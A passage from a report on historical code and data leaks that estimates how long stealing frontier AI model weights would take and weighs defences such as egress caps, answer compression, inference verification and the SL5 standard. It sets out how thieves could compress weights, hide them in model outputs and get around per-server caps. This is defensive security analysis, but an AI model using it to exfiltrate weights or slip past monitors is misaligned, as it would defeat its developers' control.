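The leaked code was often old, which made it less useful to competitors, but it could still reveal flaws in current products. When the Windows 2000 code leaked, Microsoft was selling Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which were both based on Windows 2000 and could share any flaws that Microsoft had not since fixed.

XP was 19 years old when its code appeared, and Microsoft had ended ordinary support in 2014. It still ran on more than 1 percent of laptops and desktops, according to The Hacker News. Palo Alto Networks' *Windows XP, Server 2003 Source Code Leak Leaves IoT, OT Devices Vulnerable* found XP on 11 percent of medical imaging devices in US data from 2018 and 2019. Among X-ray machines, 21 percent used XP or Server 2003. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for such devices, but its explanation for why hospitals are slow to upgrade is convincing.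 Hospitals can't easily take the equipment out of service, and an update may require new safety checks or break the software that controls the machine.

The leak may still have added little to the danger. Attackers already had a public list of 741 flaws in XP, and Wysopal had pointed out in 2004 that people were finding serious flaws in Windows without the source code. But Microsoft had fixed many of the known flaws, and a careful hospital could have installed those fixes, whereas Microsoft would not normally fix a flaw found after support ended.

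Newer versions of Windows may also contain some of the old code. Vumetric's *Microsoft claims to love open source* (2020) notes that it is hard to know how much, and that Microsoft supported one XP-based edition, for equipment such as shop tills, until 2019. Outsiders therefore can't judge the risk from the code's age alone. They would also need to know which parts are still in use and whether Microsoft has changed them.

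## How long a large theft takes, and whether limits on outbound data would stop it

The Windows XP and Server 2003 code that leaked in 2020 was 2.9 GB, which a connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) could transfer in about four minutes. The weights of a frontier model are hundreds of times larger, so their owner has more time to notice the copying. Limiting outbound data can give the owner even more time.

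### How to calculate the time

The shortest time a transfer can take is:

time = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16.8 trillion bits, or 2.1 TB. Sending it over a line of 1 gigabit per second takes 16,800 seconds, or about 4.7 hours.

The same formula gives the average rate a thief needs to finish within a given time. All the rates in this table are calculated rather than measured during a theft.

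| Data | Volume | Time | Average rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony, 2014, confirmed | About 0.25 TB | 60 days | 0.4 Mbit/s |
| Sony, 2014, largest reported claim | 100 TB | 60 days | 154 Mbit/s |
| Sony, 2014, largest reported claim | 100 TB | 1 year | 25 Mbit/s |
| Nvidia, 2022, claimed | 1 TB | 7 days | 13 Mbit/s |
| Nvidia, 2022, claimed | 1 TB | 1 day | 93 Mbit/s |
| Electronic Arts, 2021, claimed | 0.78 TB | 1 day | 72 Mbit/s |
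| Insomniac, 2023, published | 1.67 TB | 7 days | 22 Mbit/s |
| Model weights | 2.1 TB | 1 day | 194 Mbit/s |
| Model weights | 2.1 TB | 1 year | 0.5 Mbit/s |

If the Sony intruders got in through the email of September 2014, they had at most sixty days. Lapsus$ claimed to have been inside Nvidia for a week. The other times are assumptions for comparison.

Most of these rates are low for a large company. Even 100 TB in 60 days would use only about 15 percent of a 1-gigabit line, so the speed of Sony's connections does not rule out the largest claim. But the attackers would have had to send out about 1.7 TB every day, and nobody has published evidence that they did.

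Real transfers take longer than the formula suggests. The thief shares the connection with everyone else at the company, and the receiving computer may be slower than the sending one.

### Why large transfers go unnoticed

Companies with large files usually also have a lot of network traffic, which may be how the Sony thieves hid their uploads. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that companies serving AI models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres.

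The destination of stolen data can also look harmless. The group that spied on the chip maker NXP sent archives of stolen files to ordinary cloud storage services, which many employees use for legitimate work. A monitoring system that checks only for suspicious addresses would miss these transfers.

Sending the data slowly makes a transfer even harder to notice. A thief who spreads 2.1 TB over four months sends about 17 GB a day, less than a fifth of the size of Insomniac's *Spider-Man 2*.

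Victims often record a theft without recognising it. Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied more than 750 incidents for its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026). It found that the evidence was often in the victim's logs, but staff had to piece it together from several disconnected systems during the attack. Many organisations run 50 or more security products. Palo Alto Networks sells a single platform to replace them, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, though the diagnosis fits what happened at Sony and Nx.

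Few companies seem to limit how much data can leave their networks each day. No public account of the thefts from Sony, Nvidia, Electronic Arts or Insomniac mentions such a limit. A strict one would also be difficult for a game studio to work under, because at 50 GB a day, sending one copy of *Spider-Man 2* to an outside tester would take two days.

### How long intruders stay

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median dwell time at 14 days for the intrusions that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. Intrusions that involved BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access, lasted 393 days on average, which is close to the 14 months that Nevo gives for SolarWinds.

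The next table shows how slowly a thief could copy 2.1 TB in each of these periods (again, the rates are arithmetic).

| Dwell time | Intrusions it describes | Data per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Median of all cases in 2025 | 150 GB | 14 Mbit/s |
| 122 days | Median of espionage cases | 17 GB | 1.6 Mbit/s |
| 393 days | Average of BRICKSTORM cases | 5.3 GB | 0.5 Mbit/s |

The 14-day median dwell time is a poor guide to how long a quiet theft of weights would go unnoticed, because extortionists often reveal the intrusion themselves by contacting the victim. Attackers informed the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases and 14 percent of all cases. Across all cases, victims found the first evidence themselves 52 percent of the time, up from 43 percent in 2024, and third parties told them in the remaining 34 percent.

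The espionage figures are more relevant, but they may still be too low, since they leave out every intrusion that nobody has discovered.

Long intrusions can also last longer than the victim keeps logs. Mandiant describes keeping logs for 90 days as standard practice. If an owner with that policy discovered an intrusion after 393 days, they would have no logs from roughly the first ten months and might never find out whether the weights were stolen. Mandiant recommends keeping logs longer and storing them centrally, where an intruder on one machine can't delete them.

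Some intruders avoid monitored machines. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), espionage groups target routers and other network devices, which often can't run the security software companies install on their computers. These devices also have little storage, so investigators find few traces. Mandiant adds that intruders can copy a server's entire virtual disk from the storage system underneath it, without logging in to the server. That method might suit a thief who wants very large files, although Mandiant's example is a database of user accounts.

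### A patient intruder at F5

The theft from F5 is an example of a long intrusion. F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products manage and protect network traffic for large organisations. It detected the intrusion on 9 August 2025 and disclosed it on 15 October in a filing with the US financial regulator, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025).

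F5 said a state's hackers had "maintained long-term, persistent access to, and downloaded files from, certain F5 systems", in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *F5 data breach* (2025). The hackers took part of the BIG-IP source code. Computer Weekly's *F5 admits nation-state actor stole BIG-IP source code* reports that they targeted the company's product development environment and also took information about flaws F5 was still fixing. A few of the files described how customers had set up their systems.

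Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, reports that investigators have linked the theft to an espionage group based in China. Independent reviews found no evidence that the intruders had altered F5's code.

F5 did not say in its statement when the intruders got in or how much they copied. The case is good evidence that a state can stay inside a security company for a long time, but it does not show that anyone moved terabytes.

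A source code repository can be copied out in minutes or hours, so the intruders probably stayed in F5's network for other reasons. One may have been that F5 kept writing new reports about flaws, while the old reports lost value as F5 fixed the flaws. A spy at an AI company could have a similar reason to stay, because the company keeps training better models.

The value of the stolen files did not depend on their size either. In an order quoted in Expert Insights' *F5 Says Nation-State Hackers Had “Long Term” Access*, CISA warned that the source code could give the thieves a technical advantage in attacking F5's products. The order gave US federal agencies until 22 October, a week after the disclosure, to install fixes or disconnect the affected systems. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* reported more than 600,000 machines behind BIG-IP products that were reachable from the internet.

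### How soon the copying starts

Criminals who want a ransom tend to work quickly. In the fastest attacks that Unit 42 investigated, thieves went from entry to exfiltration in 72 minutes, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026). KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) reports that this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions between October 2024 and September 2025, and that the figure a year earlier was 285 minutes.

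Palo Alto Networks credits the attackers' use of AI. That may be part of the explanation, but the figures do not separate it from other causes, such as thieves copying the victim's files without encrypting them.

The 72 minutes also measure only the time until thieves reach the exfiltration stage, not how long it takes to copy a terabyte. A thief who began copying after 72 minutes over a full 1-gigabit line would finish taking 2.1 TB about six hours after the break-in. Finding the weights and getting permission to read them would probably take longer than that at a well-run company.

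A security team may have almost no time to investigate a minor alert. Mandiant found that when one criminal group broke in and handed the access to another, the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Sean Malone, BeyondTrust's security chief, argues in SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* that companies now need controls that quickly stop and contain an attack, because otherwise they will only respond after the fact.

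### What an egress limit can do

An egress limit is a control of this kind, because it works even if nobody notices the theft. Let L be the amount of data that may leave per day, and let c be the factor by which a thief can shrink the weights before sending them. The shortest possible theft then takes:

time in days = size ÷ (c × L)

Under a cap of 50 GB of outbound data a day, a thief would need 42 days to send out 2.1 TB of weights. If the thief can shrink the weights tenfold, that falls to 4.2 days.

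| Cap per day | Full 2.1 TB | Shrunk tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 2.1 days | 5 hours |
| 50 GB | 42 days | 4.2 days |
| 5 GB | 420 days | 42 days |
| 0.5 GB | 11.5 years | 420 days |

Whether 42 days is long enough depends on how quickly the owner discovers intruders. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same every day and the owner discovers half of all intruders within M days. The chance that a thief remains undiscovered for T days is then 0.5^(T/M).

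With Mandiant's overall median of 14 days, a thief who needs 42 days has a 12.5 percent chance of finishing, and with the espionage median of 122 days, the chance is 79 percent. If the thief can shrink the weights tenfold, these chances rise to 81 and 98 percent. A spy's chance falls below 10 percent only if the theft takes more than 400 days, which would require a cap of about 5 GB a day, or about 0.5 GB a day if the spy can shrink the weights tenfold.

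This calculation is rough, because a thief who sends data all day is probably easier to detect than one who is waiting, and AI companies may be better or worse at detection than Mandiant's clients. But it does show that a cap and good monitoring depend on each other, since a cap that delays a theft by six weeks is of little use to an owner who needs four months to find an intruder.

A cap of 50 GB a day would not have helped most of the earlier victims much. Thieves could have taken the confirmed Sony files in five days. Taking the Insomniac files would have required 33 days, which is longer than the thieves seem to have had, but they could still have taken hundreds of gigabytes, and even part of a studio's files is worth publishing. A thief with half of a model's weights generally can't run the model, so a cap protects weights better than most other files.

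### How far a thief could shrink the weights

The owner may already have shrunk the model's files somewhat. Under a cap of 50 GB a day, sending out Kimi K2's files (958.52 GB) would take 19 days, and sending out the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 (about 610 GB) would take 12.

A thief can compress a model's weights more than a company that has to serve customers, because the thief can accept more damage to the model and repair some of it later with further training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much more in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They tested two small open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

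| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 10.7 | 48.5 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points, even though it was compressed less. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Brown and colleagues gave the larger model only a twentieth as much repair training (50 million tokens instead of 1 billion).

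The paper's abstract mentions compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but the exam results don't support the upper end of that range. The highest figure, 160 times for a model with 70 billion parameters, comes from comparing the compressed weights with the originals. Brown and colleagues did not fully test how well that model still worked. Their comparison suggests that larger models may be easier to compress, which would help anyone trying to steal a frontier model, but this won't be established until someone tests the compressed models' performance.

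It therefore seems reasonable for a careful owner to plan for a thief who can shrink the weights by a factor of ten, though no test on a frontier-sized model confirms that figure. The thief would also have to do the shrinking on the owner's machines, which might expose the theft. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out this computation.

They tested three defences as well:

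- Extra training to make the weights harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 percent, which is tiny next to a tenfold reduction.
- Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, looked weak because a thief could work around it cheaply for a single layer of the model. Recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder.
- A forensic watermark in the weights survived further training without errors. Brown and colleagues prefer this defence because it is cheap, but they did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose.

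Such a watermark could show where and when a copy was stolen, but it would not slow the theft.

### The bandwidth rule in the SL5 standard

RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force has begun to turn it into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March 2026, is voluntary. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

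The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", closed-off parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only programs that need the weights run inside an enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. The limit is in hardware so that an intruder who has taken over the software can't raise it.

Each enclave must be in a single building and have no direct network links to other enclaves. To move more data out of an enclave than the limit allows, staff have to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these rules might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

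The draft leaves companies to choose a limit based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and lists the exact thresholds as an open question. The expected attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. If such an attacker could shrink 2.1 TB of weights tenfold, the limit would have to be about 290 MB a day to hold them off for two years. That is 0.027 Mbit/s, which is slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s.

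That might be enough for the draft's main use case, a company whose models do research internally. It would not be enough for a popular public service, but the draft doesn't cover those because it prohibits external connections. The draft also suggests ways to send less data, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning and letting only the results leave the enclave.

### How much data a public service has to send

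A limit on outbound data works best when a model's outputs are much smaller than its weights. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that companies need other controls if it does not hold.

It may not hold for a large text service. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users, that comes to 3 TB a day, which is more than the entire 2.1 TB model.

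Voice and video use far more data than text. By the same estimates, half an hour of voice is about 29 MB and half an hour of video about 1.1 GB, so fewer than 1,900 people each watching half an hour of generated video would receive as much data as the weights contain. Brown and colleagues suggest producing voice and video on separate servers from the ones that hold the language model, so that the limit on data leaving the language model's servers only has to allow for text.

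The total still overstates what a thief can take. If the owner checks that everything leaving the servers looks like a normal answer, the thief has to hide pieces of the weights in the answers he or she receives. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could receive at most 0.2 percent of a large service's output and use at most a tenth of that.

On these assumptions, stealing a 3.6 TB model through a text service would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days if the thief could compress it to 1/32 of its size. If the service also produced images and voice, the theft would take six days, or about four and a half hours with the same compression. Adding images and voice would therefore make the theft about a thousand times faster, a much larger gain than compression achieved in the experiments.

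### Compressing the answers

An owner can also shrink the legitimate traffic and then lower the cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that text is usually easier to compress than weights. They tested three compression methods and compared the results with sending each token as a number of about 17 bits.

Compression that preserves every word reduced the text to about 9 percent of its original size. Asking the model for a shorter version first brought it down to about 3 percent. In the most extreme method, a small model outside the protected area writes the answer and sends ten yes-or-no questions about it to a stronger model inside. Only the ten one-bit replies leave the protected area, and together they are between 0.06 and 0.4 percent of the size of a full answer.

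The table shows how long a theft could take from a service that needs its whole 50 GB a day for uncompressed text. The times are calculated from the paper's ratios.

| What leaves | Possible cap per day | Theft of 2.1 TB | After tenfold shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed answers | 50 GB | 42 days | 4.2 days |
| Compressed answers | 4.5 GB | 467 days | 47 days |
| Shortened, compressed answers | 1.5 GB | 3.8 years | 140 days |
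| Ten yes-or-no replies | 30–200 MB | 29–192 years | 3–19 years |

The answers get worse in the last row, although its result looks very good. Rinberg and colleagues looked at problems that the strong model could solve and the small model could not solve alone. With ten replies, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent of them on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

Even these results probably overstate how well the method works. The strong model had the correct solution when it replied, which it would not have in normal use. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from checking its work rather than from the strong model's knowledge. The tests covered mathematics, science and programming, where an answer is right or wrong, but not tasks like writing an essay.

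Compression that preserves every word is a safer choice for most services. But it works only if the computers on both sides of the limit produce exactly the same predictions, and small differences in hardware can prevent that. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that a thief could use these methods to fit more secret information into each bit.

### Checking that answers come from the model

The other way to counter compression is to make weights harder to hide in answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference*, Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate, trusted server repeat the model's calculations and check whether the model would plausibly have produced each token. Language models choose tokens partly at random, but two servers using the same random numbers should nearly always choose the same tokens. A thief who changes words to hide data therefore creates differences that the trusted server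 can find.

The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so some differences occur even when no one is stealing data. A thief could hide a little data in these differences. For an open model with 30 billion parameters, the checks limited the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower.

In the paper's example, a service sends "1000Gb" a day, and the checks extend the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200. These figures are consistent only if "Gb" means gigabytes, since sending the model at 1,000 gigabits a day would take eight days even without checks. The 200 days also assume that the thief sends the weights at full size. Shrinking them tenfold would reduce the time to about 20 days.

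Checks and a cap are much stronger together. If a thief can use only 0.5 percent of a 50 GB daily cap, stealing 2.1 TB takes 23 years, or 2.3 years if the thief first shrinks the data tenfold. By then the model might be too out of date to be worth having, a point Rinberg and colleagues also make about slow leaks.

The false alarm rate is less clear. The abstract puts it below 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 0.01 percent. If the rate applies to each answer, a service that produces a billion answers a day could have up to 10 million false alarms a day at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. Either would be too many for people to review, so the owner would have to look for patterns across many answers or block suspicious ones automatically.

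The checks also depend on the trusted server. If the intruder controls that one as well, it offers no protection.

### When a cap would fail

All these times assume that every byte leaving the protected area counts towards the cap. Rinberg and colleagues describe a theft in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own cap of 50 GB a day, they could together send 500 TB a day. The owner therefore needs a single cap on the total.

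The limit also has to cover remote-access connections like the ones Lapsus$ used, as well as links for backups, maintenance and transfers between data centres. Those links often carry far more than 50 GB a day in normal use. The developer's limit would not cover a second copy of the weights held by a cloud company.

A cap on network traffic also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. Brown and colleagues exclude this from their estimates by assuming that the thief has no physical access. The SL5 draft has to address it because it requires large transfers to leave on drives. It requires encryption for those drives, along with two-person supervision and controlled entrances for the areas that hold the weights. An employee who could copy 2.1 TB onto an unencrypted drive and leave with it would need only hours, however low the cap was.

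## What thieves and the public did with the files

Most of the thieves in the public record wanted money, but those who had source code to sell rarely seem to have made much from it. When keys and films were stolen, other people quickly used them.

### Ransom demands and sales

After stealing Nvidia's files in 2022, Lapsus$ first asked the company to remove a limit it had built into many of its graphics cards. The limit cut the speed at which the cards could mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, by up to half. Nvidia wanted miners to buy fewer cards and leave more for gamers. Wccftech reports that Lapsus$ threatened to sell a tool for getting around the limit unless Nvidia paid more than $1 million.

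The group then threatened to release "the entire silicon chip files" unless Nvidia made all its drivers open source by that Friday, according to the post quoted in Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak*.

There is no sign that Nvidia paid. The company said it expected no disruption to its business, Forkast reports. In May 2022 it published the source code for part of its Linux driver, but that was far less than the group had demanded, and nobody has shown that the theft influenced the decision. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the tool would have lost most of its value within about seven months.

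The thieves who broke into CD Projekt Red tried to auction the stolen files after the studio refused to pay. Video Games Chronicle's *Stolen Cyberpunk and Witcher data reportedly sold after ‘$7 million auction’* gives a starting price of $1 million and a price of $7 million for an immediate sale. The sellers soon withdrew the files, saying they had accepted an offer from outside the forum that barred them from selling or distributing the data again.

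Some reports said the files stolen from CD Projekt Red sold for $7 million, but Windows Central's *Stolen CD Projekt Red source files reportedly sold on the dark web* treats that figure as unverified. The evidence that any sale took place comes from the sellers. KELA, the security company that publicised the auction, could see their forum posts but not a payment. If someone did buy exclusive rights, it was probably a bad deal, because the studio acknowledged four months later that stolen data was circulating online.

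TeamPCP set a much lower price on GitHub's code: at least $50,000, or about $13 per repository, according to The Hacker News (2026). The group said this was not a ransom and promised "1 buyer and we shred the data on our end", but it also threatened to publish the code for free if nobody bought it. The Record calls this thinly veiled extortion, which seems right because a threat to publish mainly puts pressure on the owner.

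Lapsus$ then joined the sale, and the price rose to $95,000. On 13 June the group listed the repositories again, according to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*. The new listing suggests that no exclusive sale had happened by then. SOCRadar's *Ransomware Intelligence* (2026) marks the data as leaked, but this is weak evidence that the code became public, because the tracker is automated and may only have registered the listing.

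Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP in August 2026. One of them is accused of dealing in criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*). No public information connects that money with GitHub's code.

| Case | Price demanded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Larson Studios, 2016 | About $50,000 | Larson paid, and the thieves published the episodes anyway |
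| CD Projekt Red, 2021 | $1 million to $7 million at auction | Unconfirmed private sale, and stolen data later circulated |
| Electronic Arts, 2021 | Reportedly $28 million | No known buyer, and the thieves published files |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Upwards of $1 million, plus changes to products | No known payment, and the thieves published files |
| MSI, 2023 | $4 million | MSI refused, and the thieves published files |
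| Insomniac, 2023 | About $2 million | Insomniac refused, and the thieves published files |
| GitHub, 2026 | $50,000, later $95,000 | No confirmed sale |

Larson is the smallest company in the table and the only victim there publicly known to have paid, but it got nothing in return.

Stolen source code is hard to sell because the buyer needs programmers who can work with it and has to hide where it came from. The buyer also can't check whether the seller kept a copy. Still, any sale that both sides kept secret would be missing from this record.

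### Keys, credentials and flaws used in further attacks

The first 20 GB of Nvidia files that Lapsus$ published included the two stolen signing certificates. Within days, criminals were using them to sign malware, as TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* reports.

Both leaked Nvidia certificates had expired, which would normally make them useless. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows treats certificates issued before 29 July 2015 more leniently, presumably to keep old hardware working. As a result, Windows could load malware that appeared to come from Nvidia.

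The keys stolen from MSI could do harm for longer. The firmware analysis company Binarly (2023) found keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products. It also found keys for Intel Boot Guard that affected 166 products, although many press reports give 116. Boot Guard makes the processor check the firmware's signature before the computer starts. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of the key permanently into the hardware, so MSI could not replace the key in computers it had already sold.

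A thief with MSI's keys can sign malicious firmware but still has to get it onto a computer, for example by tricking the owner into installing a fake update. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* cites security experts who expected the danger to last a long time. There seem to be no public reports of an attack that used the keys, but malware in firmware is hard to find.

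In February 2004, days after the Windows 2000 code appeared online, someone published a way to attack Internet Explorer 5 with a specially made image. According to SecurityTracker (2004), this person claimed to have found the flaw by reading the leaked code and named the file that contained it, which makes the claim credible.

The leak gave attackers a flaw that Microsoft knew about but had not fixed for everyone. According to eWeek's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web*, Microsoft replied that it had already found the flaw itself and fixed it in Internet Explorer 6 Service Pack 1. This did not help people who still used version 5. CERT/CC (2004), a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, refers them to a security bulletin that came out at the end of July, more than five months after the attack became public.

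Thieves also use stolen credentials to steal more files. In March 2026 TeamPCP put malware into Trivy, a program that checks other software for flaws. Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Confirms LAPSUS$ Hackers Leaked Its Stolen GitHub Data* (2026) reports that attackers used credentials stolen in that attack to get into the repositories of Checkmarx, a security company, and publish malicious versions of some of its products. Lapsus$ later published 96 GB of Checkmarx's data, and the company confirmed the leak.

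*Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes a contest in which TeamPCP offered $1,000 for the largest attack using its malware. The group also said it would buy any useful access the contestants obtained. Criminals seem more willing to pay for a way into a company than for its source code, probably because they can use a credential immediately.

### Hobbyists who used the code

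Hobbyists have made the most open use of leaked code. The people who built Windows XP and Server 2003 from the files leaked in 2020 had to fill gaps with parts from finished copies of Windows. Their versions had little practical use, since anyone who wanted to run XP could already find a complete copy.

The source code of *Grand Theft Auto V* appeared online on 24 December 2023, and many people believe it came from the 2022 theft at Rockstar. Hobbyists built the game from the code, modified it, and searched it for traces of cancelled expansions. By then the game had been on sale for ten years and depended heavily on its online version. A copy of the code does not include the servers that Rockstar controls for that version, or the other players.

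Nintendo's fans were mainly interested in the history of its games. In files leaked in July 2020, they found parts of an unused model of Luigi, Mario's brother, for *Super Mario 64*, which confirmed a rumour dating from the game's release in 1996. They also found early designs for characters and levels that Nintendo had never made public. None of this competed with a product Nintendo was selling, but the leak took away the company's choice about whether to publish it.

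### Why Wine and ReactOS turn away people who have read leaked code

The developers of Wine and ReactOS could have used the leaked Windows code better than almost anyone else, because both projects have to reproduce the behaviour of Windows in detail. Wine is free software that runs Windows programs on other operating systems, and ReactOS is a free operating system meant to be compatible with Windows. Yet Wine's developers refuse contributions from anyone who has seen Windows source code, with a few exceptions for add-on components, and ReactOS's developers also reject work based on leaked code.

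Copyright protects Microsoft's code, but it generally doesn't stop others from writing different code that does the same job. A US court asks whether the defendant had access to the original and whether the two works are substantially similar. Some similarity is hard to avoid when two programs have to behave identically. A programmer who has never seen the original can explain it as coincidence or necessity, but that explanation is much weaker coming from someone who has read the leaked files.

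A company can also break trade secret law by using information it knows is stolen, even if it rewrites every line.

The careful way to copy a product's behaviour is to use a clean room. One team studies the product and describes what it does in writing, and a second team that has never seen the original code writes a new program from the description. Companies used this method in the 1980s to make computers compatible with IBM's. The method does not make stolen source code safe to use, because the first team must have obtained its information lawfully.

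Suspicion alone can create a lot of work for a software project. In 2006, ReactOS began an audit of its code after a developer alleged that some of it came from improper study of Windows. A Microsoft engineer made a similar accusation in 2019, which the project denied.

A commercial rival has far more to lose from using leaked code than a volunteer project does, because it has money that a court can award to the owner. Its employees might also report it, and it has to sell its product openly, where the owner can examine it. These risks may explain why no large software company is known to have used the leaked Windows code. They would not deter a buyer outside the reach of the courts, or one who only used the code internally.

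### What leaked films cost the studios

Viewers of a leaked film face none of these difficulties, so films are the best place to look for lost sales. *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* was downloaded millions of times but still took about $85 million in its first weekend in North America. *The Expendables 3* took about $16 million in its first weekend there, a little over half as much as the previous film in the series. But its poor reviews may also have reduced sales, and we can't tell from a single film what it would have earned without the leak.

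In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Pre-Release Movie Piracy*, Ma, Montgomery and colleagues (2014) compared many films from the late 2000s. They used records from a file-sharing site to see when pirated copies appeared, and added this information to a standard model for forecasting box office revenue, which allows for other differences between the films.

Films that leaked before their release earned 19.1 percent less on average than films that leaked afterwards. All of these films leaked, so the estimate covers only the added loss from an early leak and excludes any harm from piracy after release.

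The main doubt is that leaks are not random. Pirates might target the most anticipated films, or more people might handle a troubled production, making a leak more likely. The model can correct only for measured differences. Early leaks are also uncommon, so the estimate depends on a minority of the films. It covers cinema tickets but not later sales, and it dates from before most people had a streaming service. Smith, one of the paper's four authors, worked at a research centre that has received money from Hollywood's trade association. This is a reason to repeat the study independently, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

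Other research broadly supports the claim that piracy reduces sales. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Expendables 3 Leak and the Financial Impact of Pre-Release Piracy*, by a co-author of the study, cites a review in which 16 of 19 peer-reviewed papers found that piracy harmed sales of films, music or other media.

The effect of piracy on box office revenue may depend on the film. TorrentFreak's *Online Piracy Can Boost Box Office Revenue, Study Suggests* summarises a study of US box office figures from 2004 to 2020 by Klaus Ackermann, Wendy Bradley and a colleague. High-quality pirated copies were associated with a 24.4 percent rise in weekly revenue for films that rely on spectacle and a 26.6 percent fall for films that rely more on story. Low-quality copies, such as recordings made in a cinema, were associated with a fall of about 24 percent across all types.

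These results do not contradict the earlier study, because they also cover copies that appeared after the release. A sharp copy of a spectacular film may advertise it to people who can still see it on a big screen. Even so, a gain that large is surprising enough to need confirmation.

### Sony's emails in the press and on WikiLeaks

Sony's emails reached a large audience, though they were never for sale. In December 2014 journalists used them to report on executives' racially insensitive jokes about President Obama, on actresses who were paid less than their male co-stars, and on the film studios' campaign against Google. Sony's lawyer demanded that news organisations destroy the stolen files, but many continued to report on them. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that the press may sometimes publish illegally obtained information of public importance if it took no part in obtaining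 it illegally.

On 16 April 2015 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, put more than 170,000 emails and 30,000 other documents in a searchable archive. The files had been online before, but only people willing to download and sort through large archives could read them until WikiLeaks let anyone search them for a name.

Amy Pascal had already announced in February that she would step down as co-chairman. Former employees sued over the exposure of their personal data, and Sony agreed to settle for up to about $8 million. In this case the harm came from what the files revealed, and it grew when someone made them easier to read.

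### How often a stolen file replaced the original

Anyone who copies a film or a signing key can use it immediately, but using source code or chip designs also requires tools, equipment and people who understand them.

| Stolen file | What else the user needs | Did it replace the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Film | A video player | Yes, for some viewers |
| Signing key | Ordinary signing software | Yes, wherever devices accepted the signature |
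| Windows source code | Build tools and missing parts | Only for hobbyists |
| Game source code | Build tools, art files and often online servers | Hardly at all |
| Chip design | A foundry and expert engineers | No known case among these thefts |
| Turbine control code | Matching turbines and someone who knew the code | Yes |

In 2011 the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel recruited an engineer in Austria who worked for American Superconductor (AMSC), a US company that supplied Sinovel's control software. The engineer stole the source code and adapted it for Sinovel's turbines, so Sinovel could run them without buying the software. According to the US Justice Department, AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and the company agreed to pay $57.5 million in compensation.

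Unlike most people who download leaked code, Sinovel already owned the machines that the code controlled, as a customer, and had hired someone who knew how the code worked. The courts took seven years to reach a verdict, and the compensation was far smaller than the loss.

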